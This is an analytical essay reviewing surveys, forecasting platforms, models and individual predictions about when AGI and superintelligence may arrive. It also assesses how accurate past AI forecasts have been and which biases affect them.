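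The best-known surveys and forecasting sites mostly cover AI that matches or beats people at their work, which is closer to AGI than to ASI. Some of the forecasts also depend on a condition that other people leave out when quoting them.

### AI Impacts' survey of 1,580 researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The project emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

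One question asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, while others gave the chance that it would arrive within each of several fixed periods. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

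Researchers needn't agree on the year when their average forecast reaches 50%, or even think that year likely. If one researcher were certain of 2030 and another of 2100, the average would reach 50% in 2030, which the second researcher would consider impossible.

Portfolio reports that the 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The largest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released. The 2024 survey predates the models released in 2025 and 2026, so a survey taken today would probably give an earlier date.

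AI Impacts asked other respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, and they gave much later dates than those for HLMI: 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. In the 2024 survey, the gap was 56 years. This gap is hard to defend. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too, and the dates should be about the same. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves.

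In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the later date to deployment. They write that full automation of labour requires both machines capable of the work and businesses that adopt them. But the question was about when machines could do the jobs, and AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

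Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and phrasing may account for some of it. Perhaps people who picture a surgeon or a plumber notice obstacles that they overlook when asked about "every task". If so, 2098 could be the more carefully considered answer, but it could be the less careful one if people find it hard to imagine a familiar job disappearing. An expert forecast that moves by half a century with the wording can't support much confidence in any particular year. Sarma and colleagues report that even different ways of asking about the same milestone can shift the date by ten to 15 years.

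For both dates, AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without "major negative disruption", a condition that appears in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. A world war would presumably count as a disruption, and a worldwide ban on AI research might as well. Respondents therefore had to set aside many of the ways in which somebody might stop advanced AI, so the 2042 date is not evidence that nobody will.

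Enthusiasts and worriers may have been more likely to answer the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of only 15%. Grace discusses this possibility in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI earlier, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

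Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. If anything, the sampling may therefore have made the forecast too late. Even a representative sample of AI researchers could be wrong, though. Grace herself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

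### The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs the panel whose median expert is less optimistic than the laboratory heads. It asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for numerical predictions about AI, then checks them as events unfold. It last asked about AGI in April and May 2026 and published the answers that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

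Its definition of AGI requires an AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In accounting, for example, it would have to be better than nine out of ten accountants. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The experts' median date for this, assuming it happens, was 2050.

It would be easy to summarise this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but that leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. The overall chance by 2050 is very roughly

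0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40%. The year in which the overall chance reaches 50% must come later, when the conditional chance has risen to 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The sum is only approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and the panellist in the middle on one question needn't be in the middle on the other.

The institute put the same question to superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and their median date was 2047. Although this is earlier than the experts' date, the superforecasters may not be more bullish. If they gave AGI only a 60% chance of arriving before 2100, for instance, their answer would imply a 30% chance by 2047, which could easily be lower than the experts' chance by that year.

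The question also depends on when most of a panel agrees that AGI exists. The panel might agree years after AGI arrives, or before it does, so the date could be wrong in either direction even if the forecasters understand the technology perfectly.

The institute has also published a forecast for a much nearer date, 2030. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by then, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. The average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves about half for something in between.

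The rapid scenario is close to the institute's definition of AGI, but not identical. A 23% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2050 would put more than half of that 40% probability in the first few years. The experts may believe this if they expect AI either to succeed soon or to run into a serious obstacle. But a reader replied to the post that it had quite possibly misreported the answers to the scenario question, so the 23% is weak support for an early date.

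### Metaculus and its tests for AGI

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events. Users spread their probability over possible dates and can revise it whenever they like, and the site combines their forecasts into one. Its list of questions on AGI showed these medians on 26 July 2026:

- 23 August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters.
- October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900 forecasters.

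These dates are far earlier than 2050, partly because they are for less capable systems. Metaculus needs tests that it can apply without dispute. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a set of tests that includes school-level mathematics and an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The tests for the general system are harder, and include talking for two hours with people trying to expose it as a machine and assembling a complicated model car. An AI could pass all of these tests without being far better than the best humans at nearly everything, and it could still be worse at accounting than a good accountant.

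Metaculus' users also choose whether to take part, and people who expect AI to transform the world soon may be keener to forecast it. But they can change their answers the day a new model appears, whereas AI Impacts' respondents answered once, two years ago. The July readings predate the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November, so the current medians may well be different.

Definitions and selection explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. They also find that surveys, forecasting sites and models based on compute have all moved toward earlier dates, and they treat this as stronger evidence because they consider the methods independent. That independence is doubtful, because the people who answer surveys read the forecasting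 sites, and both they and the forecasters read about the models.

### The AI Futures model and automated research

Surveys collect beliefs without requiring anyone to explain them. The *AI Futures Model* (2026), by Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Alex Kastner and Daniel Kokotajlo, instead calculates dates from explicit assumptions. Its users enter how fast compute and the research workforce will grow, how much each contributes to progress, and how quickly AI will take over parts of the research. The model then simulates these steps:

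1. AI becomes an "Automated Coder", able to do all the programming at a company that is trying to build AGI.
2. AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, until it can replace the company's researchers as well as its programmers.
3. The automated researchers build better AI, which does better research. Eventually AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The authors call this top-expert-dominating AI.
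4. AI reaches ASI, when its lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over a typical professional.

The definition of ASI in the last step is better than a bare multiple of human intelligence because it compares the machine's lead with a gap that people can observe. That gap would still be hard to measure in most fields, such as how much better the best diplomat is than a typical one.

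For the first step, the model starts from METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, and projects them forward to the length at which AI could take over the coding. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that this horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

A simplified calculation shows how such an estimate becomes a date. Suppose the best model can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, and an Automated Coder must handle tasks that take 2,000 hours, about a working year. That is 125 times as long, or roughly seven doublings, which would take 28 months at four months per doubling and just over four years at seven. Requiring 4,000 hours instead of 2,000 adds only one doubling, so an error in the doubling time can matter more than a large error in the target.

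An obvious weakness of this sort of calculation is that a long programming task with a clear measure of success is easier for AI than a year of work in a real company, where goals change and colleagues disagree about them. A horizon of 2,000 hours on test tasks might therefore not be enough to replace the programmers. The full model allows for a lot of uncertainty about this, and its authors get different dates from it because they use different settings.

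The later steps matter more for ASI and have the least data behind them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a simpler model, calibrated to an example from the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI Futures Model*. In that example, AI takes 18 months to get from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the 18 months as a scenario rather than a forecast, to study how a laboratory should divide its chips between safety research, other research and customers.

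His equation for the pace of progress is nevertheless a clear statement of how chips and self-improvement interact. In the scenario's version,

pace = φ × √(x × K).

Here K is the laboratory's total compute, x is the share that goes to making AI more capable, and φ is how productive the AI is as a researcher. Because of the square root, doubling the compute speeds up research by only about 41%. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that, with the same compute, AI does research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start.

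In this scenario, growth in compute and AI's improvement at research contribute about equally to the speed of progress, assuming φ rises by the same proportion with each step in capability. The 18 months would become about 32 if compute stopped growing but AI kept getting better at research, and about 30 if compute kept growing but AI got no better at it. Without either, the same progress would take nearly seven years. Data centres alone would therefore still produce that progress, but more slowly.

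That result follows from the assumptions. A researcher who thinks that AI will be slow to acquire research taste, or that more chips can't speed up some experiments, would enter different numbers and get a longer wait. The model is useful because it shows where that researcher and Kokotajlo disagree, but it can't settle who is right.

### Researchers who disagree

Individual researchers differ even more than the surveys suggest, and many of the most famous avoid giving a precise date. But Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He had been giving that date for more than a decade.

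Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wrote on Twitter in May 2023 that he expected digital intelligence to overtake people in five to 20 years (2028 to 2043), "but without much confidence". More recently he has talked more about the danger than about when it will happen. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in September 2026 he agreed on the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not unreasonable, and added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. He must therefore give at least a 10% chance that AI capable of this will exist by 2036, though it might not need to be ASI.

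Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has also shortened his timeline. He said in a TED talk that researchers used to think AI of this kind was decades or centuries away, but "it might be just in a few years".

Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He thinks human-level AI is possible but that researchers need a different design for it. If he is right, extrapolating from the progress of these models gives the wrong date for its arrival, however carefully it is done.

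In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's optimism, disputed that OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is AGI, Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. So researchers now disagree about whether AGI has already been achieved, which makes forecasts of it harder to interpret.

This disagreement was common among the 103 researchers whom the technology site Cybernews polled between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% think AGI already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% expect it in three to five years. About two thirds thus think AGI is here or will be by late 2031, while 3.9% think it can't be built.

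The poll gives a much earlier date than AI Impacts' survey, but it had about a fifteenth as many respondents and its definition of AGI is easier to meet. An AI qualifies if it can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. It doesn't have to beat human workers at everything or do the work more cheaply.

Researchers' forecasts also seem to vary with where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may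 know more because they see models before anyone else does, or they may be influenced by years among colleagues who all expect the same thing. Twenty-five interviews can't show which explanation is right.

### How long from AGI to ASI?

Estimating a date for ASI from a date for AGI requires an assumption about the time between them. That time depends partly on the definition of superintelligence. HLMI, by definition, does every task better than people. It would therefore count as superintelligence under Zuckerberg's definition as soon as it arrived, but under Bostrom's it would still have to become far better than people.

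People who expect a short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence usually argue from recursive self-improvement, since a company could run a vast number of automated researchers at once, around the clock. Others expect a long gap, arguing that experiments and chip-making would still take time.

In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of HLMI, which is close to Bostrom's definition of ASI. The median respondent also thought that an argument for an intelligence explosion had an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. Opinion on that argument had hardly changed since 2016, with 54% rating its chance as at least about even, up from 51%.

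These answers imply much more doubt about ASI than the 2042 date for HLMI does on its own. Take the 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and the 60% chance of vastly better machines within 30 years, and ignore the fact that they come from different surveys:

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

That gives at least a 30% chance of something like ASI by 2072. The real figure would be higher, because HLMI could come after 2042 and ASI could still follow by 2072. But a respondent with these views would be making a tentative forecast over half a century, and could hardly call ASI inevitable.

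More recent forecasts of a sudden acceleration are also cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, presumably among superforecasters, since the experts' estimate was already higher.

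Six years of progress in two is only a threefold acceleration, far less than many stories of an intelligence explosion require. Yet the forecasters thought it would probably not happen even with AI that could beat human researchers over a month. The obstacles mentioned in the report include ambiguous goals and the time it takes to learn whether a new algorithm really improved a model. But the report also says that decades of progress could happen in years if each advance made the next one easier.

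The Cybernews poll is the only recent one of these surveys in which researchers estimated a date for ASI itself, defined there as AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Playtech reports that 5.9% of respondents think ASI already exists. Another 20.6% expect it in six to ten years, and 12.7% think it could take more than 25.

In the survey, 52.4% of respondents think that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6% think so for ASI, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Those who think ASI requires one believe that more chips running today's methods won't be enough, which contradicts the claim that data centres make ASI inevitable more directly than a late forecast does. These respondents need not expect ASI to be late, because a breakthrough could come soon. With a random sample of this size, the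 margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so there would still be a majority for ASI. But the respondents were 103 people who agreed to answer a news site's questions, and it is unclear whether they are a random sample.

The table lists AGI forecasts first, then ASI forecasts. A forecast counts as conditional if it holds only when something else happens or continues.

| Who and when | What they forecast | Result | Conditional? |
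|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI or similar** | | | |
| AI Impacts' survey, December 2024, from Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Yes: science continues without major disruption |
| The same survey | Machines could do every occupation | 50% by 2098 | Yes: the same condition |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 50% by 2050 | Yes: most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
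| The same experts, with the 80% included | The same | Roughly 40% by 2050 | No |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median of 23 August 2028 | No |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | First general AI system | Median of October 2032 | No |
| Shane Legg, October 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 | No |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026, from Playtech | AI matches a well-educated person at a wide range of tasks | 66% of respondents say it exists or will within five years | No |
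| AI Futures Project's example, used by Gan | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 18 months after an Automated Coder | Yes: an Automated Coder exists; a scenario, with no probability |
| **ASI or similar** | | | |
| AI Impacts' 2022 survey, from AI Impacts | Machines vastly better than people at all professions | 60% within 30 years of HLMI | Yes: HLMI exists |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026, from Playtech | AI considerably exceeds the best experts in a wide range of fields | 5.9% of respondents say it exists, 20.6% say six to ten years, 12.7% say more than 25 years | No |

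## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Most of the forecasts in the last two sections are for future dates, so nobody can check them yet. But people have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they predicted have passed.

The two best-known failed forecasts came from founders of the field. In 1965, Herbert Simon, who had co-written one of the first AI programs, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985 and Minsky's by the late 1990s at the latest, and machines were nowhere near either goal. Both men knew about as much about AI as anyone alive, so ignorance of the subject can't explain their mistakes.

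Famous failed forecasts are a poor sample, though, because people repeat bold predictions and forget dull ones. In the 1970s, the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed far more computer scientists than had made public predictions by then. Most of them seem to have correctly expected that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

### The study of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tried to replace anecdotes with a larger sample. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year for human-level AI. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the 50% year if the forecaster gave one. If a prediction dated only superintelligence,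 or only AI slightly below human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

The experts' dates for AI were often 50 years apart. But 21 of their 62 predictions (34%) were that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as were 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts (39%). Expert predictions, non-expert predictions and 15 predictions that had already failed all had almost the same spread.

One popular explanation for the cluster is that 20 years is near enough to make a forecaster's work sound important but too far away for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong in mid-career. Armstrong and Sotala call the experts' cluster only weak evidence of such a habit, which seems right, since two thirds of the experts chose some other period. The resemblance to failed predictions suggests that people have kept choosing similar waiting times, but one of those could still turn out to be correct. The study also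 could not show that experts are no more accurate than other people, because nobody knows the true date.

Its theoretical argument is stronger. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, and people forecasting human-level AI have neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish work that needs only effort and money, which people can schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new idea. As an example of the latter, they ask how anyone would estimate when somebody will prove the Riemann Hypothesis.

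Many of the forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's sample reasoned that AI would arrive when computers matched the brain in speed or number of connections. That follows only if no new idea is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often failed to justify this assumption. People who say that only data centres are missing also need to justify it.

### Do people predict AI for their own lifetimes?

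Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict radical technologies for just before the end of their own lives. In 1993, Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, looked at colleagues who predicted that people would one day copy their minds onto computers. Each generally gave a date around the year they would turn 70.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so a strict version of the law fails. The test doesn't rule out a looser version, that people pick a date they will live to see. But a 40-year-old who expects AI in 20 years fits that version whether or not fear of death has anything to do with the forecast.

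AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same collection, has better evidence against the looser version, that people fit their forecasts to their remaining years. If they did, older forecasters would expect AI sooner, but the correlation between a forecaster's age and the expected wait was −0.017, practically zero.

After removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person, AI Impacts had 65 predictions. It found that people writing before and after 2000 expected similar waits. The exceptions were the six predictions from before 1980, which all gave waits shorter than the 30-year median. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is about 1.6% (0.5⁶), so Simon's and Minsky's generation was probably unusually optimistic.

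### Recent forecasts by individuals

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades forecasts about 2025. The best known is Musk's 2024 prediction that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human next year". Taylor marks it mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. A CNBC headline cited in Lockwood's notes reported Musk's timeline as two years instead of one. That version is harder to grade, because by late 2026 AI had helped with what seems to be a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis but still made basic errors in projects with many steps.

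Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. Taylor judges this false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. Anyone grading the prediction has to decide what to measure and whose code to include. Amodei was wrong if he meant software in general, as most listeners would have assumed, but he may have been much closer if he meant lines of code written at the companies most enthusiastic about AI.

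Taylor also lists forecasts whose dates have since passed. One, by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser, was that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Whether he was right depends on the success rate required, which he didn't specify. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and found that it could do tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. At 50% success, METR put the figure at 16 hours or more.

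| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025, or 2026 in the CNBC version | Superhuman at some tasks, poor at others | Miss for 2025; unclear for 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | September 2025 | False, according to Taylor, unless lines are what counts | Miss |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem | End of 2025 | None did | Miss |
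| Victor Taelin, 2024 | AI that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does | End of 2025 | Not achieved | Miss |
| The X user kimmonismus, 2025 | The AI agent Manus replaces half of white-collar jobs | Six months later | It didn't | Miss |
| The X user chatgpt21, 2025 | 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | End of 2025 | 37.2% | Miss |
| Miles Brundage, 2025 | AI able to cause an incident with hundreds dead or billions in damage | End of 2025 | No strong sign of it, but he forecast an ability and not an incident | Unclear |
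| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No system does more than four of the tasks he and Brundage had set | End of 2025 | Perhaps one task done | Hit |
| Jessica Taylor, 2023 | AI still fails a certain word puzzle, or a similar one that people find easy | 2025 | She had underestimated progress | Miss, too cautious |
| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025 | Models work autonomously for eight hours | Mid-2026 | About three hours at 80% success, 16 or more at 50% | Unclear |

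Most of the incorrect forecasts overestimated how much would change. Taylor warns that this partly reflects who makes such predictions, since people who make striking predictions about the next year usually expect big changes. Marcus also had the easier side of the bet, because little changes in most years.

The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, including the Riemann Hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If Levent Alpoge's proof of November 2026 holds up, this happened about a year after they published that figure, and the panel's forecast was right, though most of its members probably expected a much longer wait.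 McLau's forecast failed. He named the wrong company, but was only eleven months out.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Groups of experts have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

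The experts' error is smaller than "five years early" suggests. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but not always the same one, for a total of three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were wrong by about three.

Other results point the same way, however. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about risks to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that for three AI benchmarks, the experts had given the results that occurred probabilities of 21% to 44%, and the superforecasters 7% to 20%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome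 the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 forecasters surveyed by the AI Digest, who were recruited mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. Many were early in their careers in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for the best model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for Cybench, a hacking test (62% against an actual 82%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified,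 a programming test (88% against an actual 80.9%).

Their largest error was about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised total of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and predicted a tripling, they would have reached only $19.2 billion.

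Forecasts for 2026 have also tended to be too low. In the spring, the institute's median expert predicted that AI's time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos came within 20 minutes of that figure before the survey closed.

*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) covers ten forecasts its author made in January about what AI would do that year. Five tasks were given about an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, so if those probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten by the end of the year. By mid-August, it had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in that year's Olympiad, and had probably made a simple story game. It had also, at least in spirit, done research worthy of a top mathematics journal, though people doubted that AI could write the paper.

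AI had come nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. The author judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, but acknowledged that tasks which are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Lifland said in a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing, so it is fair to grade the scenario as a forecast.

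The AI Futures Project graded the 2025 portion of its own scenario, AI 2027, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, it calculated how fast progress had been as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. Combining the results by category gave about 65%.

AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, which its authors found surprisingly slow. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

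The grade depends on the averaging method. If each prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and the authors didn't want those to dominate. Compute mostly grew on schedule, while the AI abilities predicted in the scenario fell further behind.

AI's time horizon grew at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the authors' model, but at 66% when compared with a graph of the model that they had drawn incorrectly. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said the scenario had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from a wrong starting point rather than slow progress.

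To turn the grade into a new date, stretch the calendar. From April 2025 to the start of 2027 is about 21 months, and at 65% of the pace the same progress takes

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months,

which runs to the end of 2027. Superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029 in the same way. The authors expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and allowing for that gave them mid-2030. In a later update, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they moved their own forecasts slightly earlier.

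The calculation assumes that the whole scenario slows down evenly. But the 2025 predictions were about test scores, revenue and chips, and their accuracy is weak evidence about the later chapters, which depend on AI improving itself.

Kokotajlo's earlier record is better. In 2021, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right, although its writer co-wrote *AI 2027* and so is not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo expected America to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

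Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, known as "bio anchors", forecast the growth of data centres fairly well but greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, by comparison with the brain, and when developers could afford it. A retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, finds that she was about right on spending and the price of compute, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30% a year, and Alexander puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a gain of 1.3⁵, or 3.7 times, and the second a gain of 3⁵, or 243 times.

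### Can a good record on benchmarks be carried over to ASI?

Cotra also came third among the 421 forecasters in the AI Digest's survey, so a forecaster can predict the next year well and still make a large error in a long-range model. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the questions whose answers are known was almost uncorrelated with their views on risks by 2100. In the AI Digest's survey, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

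Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, an AI entrepreneur who has argued that it will take several more decades. Erdil could expect equally fast progress on benchmarks, because he thinks they are a worse guide to how close AGI is than Lifland does, and scoring more benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle that disagreement.

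The long list of failed forecasts is not much use either. Every forecast of ASI whose date has passed has failed, since nobody has built it, and this would be just as true if ASI were to arrive next month. The usual way to check forecasters is to see whether the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks the resolved forecasts to do this. Even the arrival of ASI would add only one case, because it would happen only once.

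The record justifies wider forecast ranges. Prominent individuals have mostly predicted advances too early, while expert panels have mostly underestimated benchmark scores, and no one has shown how to correct for both errors. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala similarly recommended adding a great deal of uncertainty to any predicted date for AI. A forecaster who takes that advice might still think ASI likely by 2035, but would struggle to justify the probability of 95% or more that "inevitable" implies.

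### Selection, incentives and moving definitions

Selection has the most direct evidence. People who think human-level AI is a century away are unlikely to spend their careers on it, so those who do work on it probably expect it sooner than an equally informed outsider would. In AI Impacts' version of the MIRI collection, the median prediction made since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers.

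People also volunteer exciting predictions more readily than dull ones. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. Its *AI Timelines* estimates that the bias from who becomes an expert shifts forecasts by decades, more than the bias from who speaks up.

The samples are small (13 AGI researchers and 16 others), and only about half of the surveys gave later dates than the public statements. The 18-year gap could also mean that AGI researchers know something the others don't.

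The evidence on incentives is weaker. Company leaders profit from predicting early dates, and Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts "fall far short" of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But the same gap would appear if the people who founded AI companies already believed in early dates, or if the leaders had seen better models than anyone else. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need something like forecasts from the same person before and after they acquired shares.

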